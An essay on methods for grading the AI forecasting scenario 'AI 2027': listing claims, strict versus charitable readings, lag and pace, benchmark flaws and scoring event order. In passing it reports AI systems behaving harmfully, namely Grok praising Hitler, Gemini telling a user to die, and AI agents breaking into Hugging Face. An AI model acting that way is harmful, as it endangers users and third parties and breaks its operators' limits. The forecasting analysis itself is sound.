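A margin note in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's data centres 2.5 million H100-equivalent chips in late 2025. At $100 billion and 2 gigawatts, that works out at $40,000 and 800 watts per chip, so the three figures are nearly three descriptions of one purchase. Whoever makes the list can note beside each claim any other claim it restates or depends on, and do the arithmetic of combining them later.

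### What a scorecard tends to miss

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that benchmarks and revenue get rigorous grades, while claims about alignment can't be graded until something goes wrong. The list favors claims that are easy to check, which are mostly numbers, so the score mainly tests the parts of the story that extend a trend. It is weak evidence of whether companies and governments will behave as they do in the story, even though both endings depend on their behavior.

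The tracker shows that a list can cover more of the story. Its maker found that the security and governance predictions were running ahead of the capability ones, a pattern that couldn't be seen in 15 mostly technical numbers. His main example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which he matches to Agent-2's hacking skill in early 2027. But he had to decide that these were the same kind of event, and people who look for matches to a story usually find some.

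One way to reduce this problem is to look for physical evidence of a strategic claim. In the story, China builds its central data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant, and outsiders could notice construction there. But China could choose another site, so the absence of a data centre at Tianwan wouldn't refute the strategic claim. If a claim would leave no such evidence, it should stay on the list, marked as ungraded and with the reason given, so that readers can see how much of the story the score leaves out.

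### One paragraph as a list

The early 2026 chapter has a paragraph comparing Agent-1 to a human worker. With its margin notes, it gives these five rows:

| Claim | Due | Measure and source | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A public model scores 80% on OSWorld | 30 April 2026 | Original test, one attempt per task, published score | Agent-1's release |
| 2. A public model scores 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 30 April 2026 | Full set of tasks, one attempt each, published score | Agent-1's release |
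| 3. A public model scores 1.3 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering | 30 April 2026 | Full set of tasks, against human experts given 8 hours | Agent-1's release |
| 4. AI companies' revenues triple during 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of companies named in advance, against December 2024 | None |
| 5. The leading AI company reaches a valuation of $1 trillion | 31 December 2025 | Latest funding round or share sale | Row 4 |

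The date in row 5 is debatable. The margin note seems to place both the revenue and the valuation in 2025, but it's attached to the early 2026 chapter, so 30 April 2026 would also be defensible. In the same note, annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion and the United States adds over 5 gigawatts of power for AI, which would make two more rows.

The score leaves out Agent-1's knowledge of facts and programming languages, because models on sale in April 2025 already knew a great many of both. It also leaves out the comparison to a scatterbrained employee, which is too loose to grade, though rows 1 to 3 make it somewhat more concrete. The claim that Agent-1 can't beat video games it hasn't played before is worth adding to the list, because it predicts a weakness. If a public model could do this by April 2026, the scenario was too slow on that point.

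Row 3 may stay empty for a while. The tracker's maker said in 2026 that he hadn't seen a clean published RE-Bench score of 1.3 or more. If nobody has run the test properly, the row is still open and shouldn't count as a miss.

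## Resolving vague claims strictly and charitably

A judge with a fixed list of claims still has to decide what would make each one true. The judge can check a claim about a benchmark score against the actual score. The judge can grade a vaguer claim, such as "they struggle to get widespread usage", either strictly, by its exact words, or charitably, by the most reasonable reading of its intended meaning.

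Choosing a strict or charitable reading can change the result a lot. When the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 chapters, it found that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but that most of the predictions made in words were on pace. Some of that difference may be real, but some probably comes from the grading, because a judge can interpret a written prediction more generously than a benchmark score.

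### What each reading is good for

Strict grading stops authors from claiming credit for whatever happened. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. When critics said this hadn't happened, he pointed to devices in shirt pockets and music players that people wore as pins. If devices in pockets count, the prediction could hardly have failed. Strict judges are also more likely to agree with one another, since they only have to interpret the words as written.

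Charitable grading keeps a correct idea from failing on an incidental detail. For example, *AI 2027* claimed that coding agents would take instructions "via Slack or Teams". *AI 2027* explains in a margin note that it expected coding agents to become more like Devin, which takes on whole tasks as a colleague would. Programmers did start handing over whole tasks, so marking the claim wrong because of the chat software would tell a judge very little about AI.

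Strict grading also discourages detail. If AI 2027 had predicted only that coding agents would become more autonomous, it would have passed. Forecasters who notice this will leave the details out, so a purely strict standard can reward the vagueness it was meant to prevent.

A determined judge can nearly always find a charitable reading that makes a vague claim true. One limit is to accept only readings that someone could have found in the text in April 2025. A reading based on the note about Devin meets that test. The note beside "widespread usage" helps less because, despite beginning with "Specifically", it gives only the predicted OSWorld score, which doesn't measure how many people use agents.

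### Eight claims graded both ways

The table applies both readings to eight claims from the chapters for 2025 and 2026. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

| Claim | Due | Strict | Charitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advertisements present agents as personal assistants that can, for example, order a burrito | August 2025 | Open | Right |
| 2. Coding agents take instructions via Slack or Teams | August 2025 | Wrong | Right |
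| 3. Computer-using agents struggle to get widespread usage | August 2025 | Right | Right |
| 4. Models never quite finish training, because companies keep updating them | December 2025 | Right | Right |
| 5. Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leading company | December 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6. Deployed models no longer cause incidents as extreme as in 2023–2024 | December 2025 | Wrong | Open |
| 7. A leading model could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | December 2025 | Open | Right |
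| 8. The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders | August 2026 | Wrong | Open |

For claim 1, the AI Futures Project cites ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. An animation at the top of the release post shows it booking a trip on Expedia. A charitable judge would accept that as close enough to ordering a burrito. A strict judge would need more than one animation to conclude that companies' advertisements emphasised the words "personal assistant".

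Whether claim 3 is right depends on which agents it covers. By early September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months, so the claim would be wrong if it covered coding agents. In the scenario, though, the claim follows directly from the passage about computer-using agents, and coding agents are described separately as a success. The project confirms that the computer-using agents struggled, but it gives no usage figures, and nobody had said how much usage would count as widespread.

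On claim 4, one reader gave *AI 2027* a B− to B. The reader had taken the claim to mean that a model would retrain every day or week on the latest text from the internet, and noted that everyone was still waiting for Anthropic's next model to "finish training". One author replied that this kind of continual learning comes in early 2027. The text supports this reply, since OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day in the January 2027 chapter, while the late 2025 chapter has only frequent new versions with some extra training. The project's evidence for claim 4 is that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of one base model, which outsiders generally guess but OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Even without that guess, companies were plainly releasing updated versions often.

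Claim 5 fails even on a charitable reading. The project's own estimate of the lead is zero to two months, so even the bottom of the predicted range is too high. A commenter who was apparently one of the scenario's authors, replying to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, conceded that the race was more "neck-and-neck" than they had realised, but still thought the original guess reasonable.

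In claim 6, AI 2027 predicted that there would no longer be "any" incidents as extreme as earlier ones, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote explained that those incidents were interesting because users didn't seem to have prompted or encouraged them. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a potential counterexample but says it is unclear how far it counts, since users prompted only some of Grok's behaviour. A strict judge would call the claim false, because "any" means one incident is enough and users only partly caused this one. A charitable judge could take the claim to be about chatbots that go wrong during ordinary use, and leave it open. A prediction that such incidents would become rare would have been much easier to defend.

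The dispute over claim 7 is about what a company's safety label shows. The project judged the claim on track because OpenAI had raised its biological capability level to High and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. A commenter objected that both steps were precautionary. Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3, and OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach High. The commenter added that the studies behind these steps looked at novices, and that there was much less evidence that models could make a novice skilled enough to be dangerous, help with laboratory work rather than computer work, or get experts past their hardest problems.

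OpenAI's label means more than the commenter allowed, though it doesn't settle the matter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a model could reach High by helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Epoch's researchers thought GPT-5.2 seemed to have met this bar, but they were resolving whether OpenAI would raise the level. A company can do that without anyone showing that a real terrorist would get substantial help, so a strict judge should leave the claim open.

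The last claim, from the mid-2026 chapter, is that OpenBrain reaches SL3, a level on RAND's security scale that means protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues regraded the scenario in the summer of 2026, they thought that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve SL3, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. They added that the companies might do better if the claim were only about model weights. The text gives that reading some support, since AI 2027 mentions SL3 while describing the server that holds the weights.

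Five of the eight verdicts depend on whether the claim is read strictly or charitably. On a strict reading, two claims are right, four are wrong and two are open. On a charitable reading, five are right, one is wrong and two are open. Only the Slack claim changes from wrong to right. The gap between the two readings would be smaller for a full list of predictions, because these eight are unusually vague.

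### The argument over public salience

In their 2026 regrade, Kokotajlo and his colleagues called public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds, their biggest predictive error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more salient than a year earlier.

A commenter replied that the prediction was wrong in spirit as well as literally. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter said that most of the public had not heard about the break-in or did not care, and that most of those who did respond dismissed it as hype.

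One of the authors replied that the commenter was comparing public awareness with what it should be, when the right comparison was with the scenario, in which awareness also falls far short. The commenter said this missed the point. In the commenter's view, people who work on AI have a biased impression that the public cares more, because they mostly hear from others who are excited or worried about AI, and they hadn't corrected for that. The author accepted that people who knew nothing else should trust the one chosen survey over the authors' impressions, but said readers might have noticed the change themselves or have other measures in mind, such as the number of members of Congress who talk about catastrophic risks from AI. The author also wondered whether salience belongs in a grade of speed.

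The survey was probably Gallup's. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and one category of answers is the advancement of computers and technology. Gallup (2026) reported a share below 0.5% for every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it was 1%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* also shows 1% in the two polls after July. The July poll had 1,200 respondents, so a rise from 0.5% to 1% is six people.

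This is a poor measure of small changes, and it also depends on what else is happening. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April. Someone who worries about AI more than last year can still name the war.

Still, the commenter's point about biased impressions has some independent support. For a survey on AI progress in 2025, 421 people forecast what Gallup's share would be by the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast was 2%, up from about 0.4% at the start, and the result was 0.625%. A few had forecast more than 5%. So AI 2027 wasn't alone in expecting the public to pay more attention than it did.

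Other measures are mixed, so anyone who chooses among them after the fact can find support for either verdict. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but still ranked 29th of 39. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put it among their top two issues. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

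The commenter was right about the method. AI 2027 had predicted a number, the measured figure didn't move, and its authors defended the prediction with their own impression. Blue Rose's ranking would have been a fair second measure if they had named it in advance. Even then, it would have shown that attention to AI was rising but that the public still cared more about most other issues. The prediction was wrong on a strict reading and still wrong, though by less, on a charitable one.

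### How much graders have disagreed before

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also tested how far charity could improve his experts' scores. Some of them said that a failed forecast had almost come true, so he rescored their forecasts with fuzzy-set adjustments, which let an outcome take values between 0 and 1 so that a near miss could earn partial credit.

Suppose an expert gives a coup a 90% chance of succeeding and it fails. Her Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81. If the judge accepts that the coup nearly succeeded and sets the outcome at 0.3, her score improves to 0.6² = 0.36.

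The adjustments most helped the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who tend to explain everything by one big idea, because they had made larger errors and offered more excuses. The foxes' lead shrank, but it disappeared only when Tetlock made very generous adjustments. His approach suggests that a judge who reads AI 2027 charitably should read rival forecasts just as charitably and see whether the ranking changes.

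Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 scored much higher when he graded them himself than when volunteers did. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked 115 of 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed 86% accuracy by counting the first two groups. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the predictions and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that their verdicts were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. The two lists divided Kurzweil's book differently, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but that can't easily explain a gap of more than 30 points.

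Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements, about 29 for each, and more than half of the grades were plainly "false". With that many graders, we can see which statements people really disagreed about.

The AI Futures Project has judged itself more strictly than Kurzweil judged himself. It brought up MechaHitler unprompted, for example. But it still chose how to read each sentence after it knew the outcome.

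Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, regraded ten of her own predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January 2026, for each of five kinds of task, she had named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had clearly done two of the ten. Anthropic's Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, not far from what a ten-year-old would need, and several systems had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

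Two more predictions had come true only on a loose reading. Several visual novels on the games store Steam are advertised as almost entirely made by AI, but Cotra thought most had probably needed more human work than the one-paragraph prompt she had specified. She had also predicted a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She decided that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

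That makes two out of ten on a strict reading and four on a charitable one. A charitable reading is an attempt to work out what the forecaster meant, so it can also worsen her score. She gave the mathematics paper a 20% chance, so her Brier score for it, where lower is better, is 0.04 if it hasn't happened and 0.64 if it has.

Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Their grades agreed on both game design predictions, but not on whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party. Fable answered that this had probably happened without being documented, while Sol answered that it hadn't happened yet, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer. Fable also answered at first that AI had made a coherent four-minute film with two characters and a plot. When Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She now calls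 both the birthday party and the film undecided, or at least not yet done.

### A protocol for vague claims

The list-maker should write down both readings of each claim before its due date. For the Slack claim, the strict reading could require that a stated share of coding agents' users give them instructions through Slack or Teams, and the charitable reading could require that users hand over whole tasks by any route. It also helps to name a second measure in case the first one fails. For example, if Gallup adds a separate category for AI, Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a prediction market on the Gallup question, will add the two shares if no respondent could be in both, and otherwise use the larger one. Another Manifold market, on whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, accepts two wordings of the poll question and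 resolves as ambiguous if nobody runs a comparable poll in the last six months of 2026.

That second market also makes Lifland the final judge. The judges of AI 2027 itself should be people who didn't write it. Authors can still help by pointing to passages that explain what they meant, as one did about continual learning, since anyone can check the passage.

At least two people should grade the claims separately, give an example for each verdict, and report how often they agreed. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who each mark 80% of claims right would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these graders agree on 80% of claims, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is fairly low. Low agreement on a claim usually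 means that its wording is too loose to grade, and the graders should mark it open instead of voting.

They should then publish both scores. The State of AI Report does something close to this for its own forecasts. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half, and 67% if a fully charitable judge counts them as hits.

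The judge should report the strict and charitable scores as a range, such as 48% to 67%, instead of averaging them. The gap between them reflects uncertainty about how to read the claims, which is separate from the uncertainty that comes from having few predictions. Grading another hundred equally vague claims would make each score more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap.

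## Measuring how far behind schedule events are

Once judges have agreed on what happened and when, they can measure how late it was, either as a lag or as a pace. Lag is the number of months by which reality trails the scenario at a given date. Pace is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, and a judge can calculate it from two lengths of time:

pace = time the scenario needs to reach today's value ÷ time that has really passed

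An event's pace is the time it took to happen in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality, both counted from 3 April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. A pace of 1 means the event happened on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means it took twice as long as in the story. The lag is the real time minus the scenario's time. The same lag means a slower pace for early events than for later ones. For example, a four-month lag is a pace of 0.33 for an event that happens six months after publication, but 0.78 for one that happens eighteen months after.

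### OpenAI's valuation

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. Counting in whole months from publication, the rise takes two months in the story and took six in reality. The lag is four months and the pace is 2/6, or 0.33.

Lifland gave the AI Futures Project's own figure as 44% in a comment on Steve Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts. The project's grading post doesn't show the calculation, but it dates both events only to the month, which is enough to explain the difference. June 2025 runs from 59 to 88 days after publication, and October from 181 to 211 days, so the pace could be anything from 28% (59/211) to 49% (88/181). If the story's company reaches $500 billion on 22 June and OpenAI got there on 1 October, the pace is 80/181, or 44%. Other pairs of dates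 would give the same result.

The pace also depends on the date of measurement. Valuations change only when investors buy shares at a new price, so the pace falls every day between sales and jumps at the next one. A judge measuring on 31 December 2025 with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation would divide the same 59 to 88 days by 272 and get a pace of 0.22 to 0.32.

In the spring of 2026, Lifland thought valuations were "about on trend", because *AI 2027* puts the leading company at $1 trillion in April 2026. A commenter replied that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at much less. Lifland pointed to prices on unofficial markets, which implied slightly more than $1 trillion for each company. If the story's valuation grows steadily from the end of June 2025 to the end of April 2026, it passes $852 billion in February. As of 30 April, valuations had therefore grown at about 0.82 times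 the story's pace by the official figure, and at least as fast as in the story by the unofficial one.

The formula also works when reality runs ahead of a prediction. The project predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. If revenue in the story grows at a constant percentage rate to $55 billion over the next year, it passes $20 billion about 34 days into 2026, which gives a pace of (272 + 34)/272, or 1.13. Lifland wrote that the project's 80% score for money averaged revenue with valuation. With valuation at 0.44, that implies a revenue pace of about 1.16, close to the 1.13 calculated here.

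### Whether one month is a small delay

In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that progress was "roughly one month behind the scenario", because by 29 September Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly reached the scores predicted for August. A commenter pointed out that August was only about four months after AI 2027's publication, so reaching the scores in late September would already have been 20–25% slower than predicted, and Claude was still a few points short. The commenter expected the scores to arrive in October or November, by which time they would have taken 40–50% longer than predicted.

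The reviewer accepted the arithmetic but thought that 25% wasn't "significantly behind". Some of the disagreement is about wording. Something that takes five months instead of the predicted four takes 25% longer, but it is 20% slower because its speed is 4/5 of the prediction. The gap between the two percentages grows with the delay, so something that takes twice as long as predicted takes 100% longer but is 50% slower.

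Another commenter measured how quickly the scores were rising and found a much larger delay. By the commenter's calculation, SWE-bench Verified scores had to rise about 15 points in five months, or 3 a month, to match the scenario. They had risen about 12 points in six months, or 2 a month, so progress was a third slower than predicted. On the original OSWorld test, the commenter estimated that progress was 46% slower. The table compares the results of each method for the same few weeks.

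| Evidence | Calculation | Pace | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5's scores, treated as close enough to the targets | 150 days ÷ 179 days | 0.84 | 1 month |
| SWE-bench Verified, 82% | 2 points a month ÷ 3 | 0.67 | 2 months |
| Original OSWorld, about 55.6% | 2.9 points a month ÷ 5.4 | 0.54 | 2.7 months |
| OSWorld-Verified, 70% with ten attempts at each task | 231 days ÷ 183 days | 1.26 | 1.6 months ahead |

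The third row starts from 38%, the score *AI 2027* gives for OpenAI's Operator, and reproduces the commenter's 46%. The fourth row assumes that the story's score rises in a straight line from 65% at the end of August to 80% at the end of April 2026. It also assumes that the two versions of OSWorld are interchangeable, as the reviewer believed.

"One month behind" was the most generous reading of Sonnet 4.5's scores, because it counted a near miss as a hit. Months were also the wrong unit for the reviewer's conclusion, because a one-month delay is a sizeable error in a prediction made four or five months ahead but a small one in a prediction made two years ahead.

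### Choosing the line to compare with

To calculate a pace, a judge needs to know where the story stands on every date, including dates it never mentions. The judge has to interpolate the missing positions, and two reasonable ways of doing so can lead to opposite conclusions.

The 80% time horizon shows how much the measured gap depends on which projection is used. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project found that the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one projection and 0.66 times the pace of another. Between AI 2027's publication and the end of 2025, those rates put reality 11 days ahead of schedule or three months behind it. Both calculations used the same METR measurements.

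The pace of 0.66 comes from the graph that the authors first published with the scenario. By their account, they chose its numbers so that a superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right time, but they later replaced it because of the mistake in its curve. In June 2025, a blogger called titotal also criticized the graph in a long critique of their timeline models. In AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors rejected most of the criticisms but thanked titotal for pointing out a few mistakes.

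The pace of 1.04 comes from the timelines model that the project published in April 2025. The model produces many possible trajectories, and the project used a central one among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The published graph is the fairer test of AI 2027's public forecast, since readers couldn't have known that the graph was wrong. The model's trajectory is the better test of whether the reasoning behind the forecast is holding up, but the project had to choose that trajectory from many others and made the comparison after seeing the data. The project adds that its newer model, released in December 2025, would have given a pace between 0.66 and 1.04. That range is a better summary than either end.

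Lines that end on the same date can also take different paths to it. If the doublings speed up mostly near the end, the line stays low through 2025 and AI models can easily keep pace with it. The AI Futures Project has given two such lines, which differ widely in December 2026. In a central trajectory from its old model, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by then. In a trajectory the project built by hand with its new model, it reaches about a working year (2,000 hours), which is four doublings longer. An AI model with a horizon of 120 hours on 31 December 2026 would be exactly on schedule by the first line and far behind by the second, so judges should say before then which line they are using.

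### The 17% score for uplift

The most misleading number in the February grading was the score of about 17% for AI R&D uplift. Newman first took it to mean that uplift was "only 17% of what they'd predicted at this point". He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, so he thought the project's overall figure of about 65% made the scenario look more accurate than it was.

Taken literally, his reading can't be right. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so 17% of a predicted uplift of 1.5 would be about 0.26, which would mean AI was making researchers about four times slower. He may have meant 17% of the predicted gain above 1, which would give a possible uplift of about 1.09, but the project didn't calculate its scores that way.

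Kokotajlo replied that the number was so low because he and his coauthors had overestimated uplift in April 2025. They now thought the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line was lower. He said this was very different from progress being only 17% as fast as expected. Lifland made the same point about the starting value, but described the number as the pace of progress being "17% slower than we predicted".

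Lifland's 17% is almost certainly a pace of 0.17, and Lifland probably meant to write "17% as fast". A pace 17% slower than predicted would be 0.83, which is close to schedule, but Lifland called the number "so low" in the same reply. The project's revised estimates also imply a pace close to zero, because they put uplift at the start of the story at about the level that reality reached nine months later. At a pace of 0.17, uplift at the end of 2025 was at the level that the story reaches in mid-May 2025, about a month and a half after publication.

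Some invented numbers show how this can happen while uplift rises as fast as predicted. Suppose uplift in the story is 1.15 in April 2025 and rises by 0.02 a month, to 1.33 in December. A later estimate puts real uplift at 1.00 in April and 1.18 in December, so the real gain is 0.18, as predicted. But the story reaches 1.18 after a month and a half, so the measured pace is 1.5 months divided by nine, or 0.17.

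Kokotajlo is right that the slope matters, and Newman corrected his article after the replies. But the low start is still an error in the forecast. In *AI 2027*, research speeds up because uplift reaches particular levels, and a world that started lower has further to go to reach them. In its August 2026 regrade, the AI Futures Project similarly said that the low score reflected a real lag behind schedule, but that "pace" described uplift less naturally than it described the other measures. It also began to estimate public and internal uplift separately, instead of grading one number against both predictions.

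Graders should report the level and slope of uplift separately and warn that both are guesses, since nobody observes uplift directly. One reader of the February grading noted that Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups from Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 30% to 700%. With a spread that wide, the claim that the slope matched the prediction is weak.

### When the yardstick fails

A low pace can also result from the measure used, and SWE-bench Verified is the best example. By the project's count, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. If the story's score rises in a straight line, progress was 0.19 times the story's pace.

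Other forecasters also overestimated progress. People who answered a survey on AI progress in 2025 predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. *Checking in on AI-2027* credited Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the 74.5%, with 80%. If the starting score had come from the same kind of test, that would be a gain of 8 of the 13 predicted points, or a pace of 0.62. The benchmark's official website, which tests every model with the same setup, showed a top score of 75% from June until October.

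Some of the benchmark's tests were also wrong. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the flawed tests would score about 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted. In practice, models can pass some of those tests, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. So the last few points on the way to 85% partly reflected something other than coding ability.

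The maker of the AI 2027 Tracker estimated in 2026 that models had probably crossed 85% on this benchmark about 10 to 12 months after the target date. Anyone checking in October 2025 would have seen a lag of one or two months. The lag then grew to most of a year, and AI coding agents became much more useful during that time.

Corrections to a single score can matter as much as flaws in the test. Epoch AI first reported the best OSWorld score for 2025 as 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6%. *AI 2027* predicts 65% for August 2025 and 80% for April 2026. On a straight line between those points, the predicted score reaches 66.3% in late September 2025 and 72.6% on 31 December, so the correction raises the pace at the end of the year from 0.63 to 1.00. A pace based on one benchmark is too uncertain to quote to two decimal places.

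Time horizons depend on the test tasks and on the definition of success. METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that the new version showed a faster trend than the old one. The project had to adjust for the change before it could calculate the 1.04. According to a ChatGPT assessment that a reader posted under the February grading, METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 if the software's maintainers judge the work instead of an automatic test. This is second-hand, but a drop of that size is more than two and a half doublings, or about ten months of progress at four months per doubling. If the stricter standard lowered every model's horizon by the same factor, the pace would hardly change, but applying it only to new models would falsely show a large delay.

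The horizons may soon become too long to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. That limit applies to horizons at 50% success, and horizons at 80% success are shorter. Still, the lower of the project's two lines for December 2026 is at 120 hours, so a judge may be able to establish only a minimum horizon. That would give only a minimum pace, which can't show that AI is behind schedule.

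At the other extreme, some measures haven't moved. The project guessed that GPT-4.5's training run, which finished before *AI 2027* came out, was still about the largest at the end of 2025. The story starts at that value, so the pace is zero. It will stay at zero until someone trains a larger model, and could then jump above 1 in a day. The survey that the project uses to measure public attention to AI has the same problem.

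### When to report months and when a ratio

Months work well for measuring delays to single events, such as a release or a new law. These events have dates but no speed, so a ratio adds little. Months are also safer in the first year after publication, when a small mistake about dates has a large effect on the ratio. A one-month mistake about when something happens in the story changes the ratio by 0.17 six months after publication, but by only 0.06 after eighteen months.

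Another advantage of the lag is that it doesn't depend on when the clock starts. Suppose the authors had settled on their valuation forecast in January 2025, and we started the clock then instead of at publication. The valuation would take five months to reach $500 billion in the story and nine in reality. The pace would be 0.56 instead of 0.33, but the lag would still be four months.

For quantities that grow continuously and that people measure often, such as revenue or time horizons, the ratio of actual to predicted speed is a better measure than the lag in months. If progress runs steadily at 0.8 of the predicted speed, the lag is 1.2 months after half a year and 3.6 months after a year and a half. Reporting the lag in months would make progress seem to be slowing even though its pace was constant.

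A judge should usually give both the delay and the pace, with the date of measurement and a range for the pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 was four months late, at a pace of 0.3 to 0.5. If a measure hasn't moved since April 2025, a judge should say so, because a pace of zero doesn't show whether the prediction is late or wrong.

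## Checking the order of events apart from their dates

If everything in *AI 2027* took 50% longer to happen, all the dates would be wrong, but the order of events would stay the same. The order changes only when some events speed up or slow down relative to others, which can mean that the story has a cause wrong. In the story, for example, the US government starts to take AI more seriously in February 2027, after OpenBrain shows officials that Agent-2 can hack almost as well as the best humans. If real officials stepped in before any company had such a model, something else must have prompted them. The lag and the pace would not reveal this because they measure each event on its own, so a judge needs a separate score for order.

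### The double penalty

Weather forecasters ran into a similar problem as their computer models became more detailed. Lledó, Haiden and colleagues describe it in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, a paper on the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. If a model predicts a downpour over one town and the rain falls on the next, the usual scores count a false alarm in the first town and a miss in the second. The same happens if the rain falls at the wrong time. The total error is twice that of a forecast with no rain, although most people would rather have had the warning. Forecasters call this the double penalty, and it can tempt them to tune their models to predict blander weather.

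A dated scenario can be marked wrong twice for one late event. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation, for example, came in October 2025 instead of June. A judge who asks each month whether the event happened that month will mark the scenario wrong in both June and October, but will mark a sceptic who said that no company would ever be worth that much wrong only in October. It's fairer to ask whether the event has happened by the end of each month. The scenario is then wrong for four months, from June to September, while the sceptic is wrong from October onwards, or for 15 months by the end of 2026.

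Other remedies allow for some error in timing. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of tests for severe weather forecasts, looks for the predicted peak temperature within 24 hours of the real one. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025), on Belgian offshore wind farms, sets separate tolerances for timing and size. LMU Munich's *Forecast Verification* describes a score that measures how far the predicted feature is from the real one, much as the lag does for a scenario.

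Lledó and colleagues tested the Fractions Skill Score, which compares the share of a neighbourhood where rain was forecast with the share where it fell, over increasingly large neighbourhoods. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is a rough lower limit for a useful forecast. For a scenario, the neighbourhood can be a window of several months. If an event is d months late and the window is n months long, the score is 1 − d/n, or zero if the window is no longer than the delay. OpenAI's four-month delay scores 0 with a four-month window, 0.5 with an eight-month one and 0.67 with a twelve-month one. The prediction was therefore useful for planning by the year but not by the quarter. An event that never happens scores 0 with any window.

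### Scoring the order

The simplest score for order is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938. The judge takes every possible pair of events and checks whether the event that comes first in the story also came first in reality:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when events happen in exactly the predicted order, −1 when the order is completely reversed, and 0 on average for random orders. Five events make ten pairs. If two neighbouring events swap places, nine pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so tau is 0.8. If all five events happen in order but ten years late, tau is still 1, so a judge should always report the lag or the pace alongside it.

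A small set of events can also score well by luck. Five events can occur in 120 orders, and five of those score 0.8 or more, so a random order would score that well about 4% of the time.

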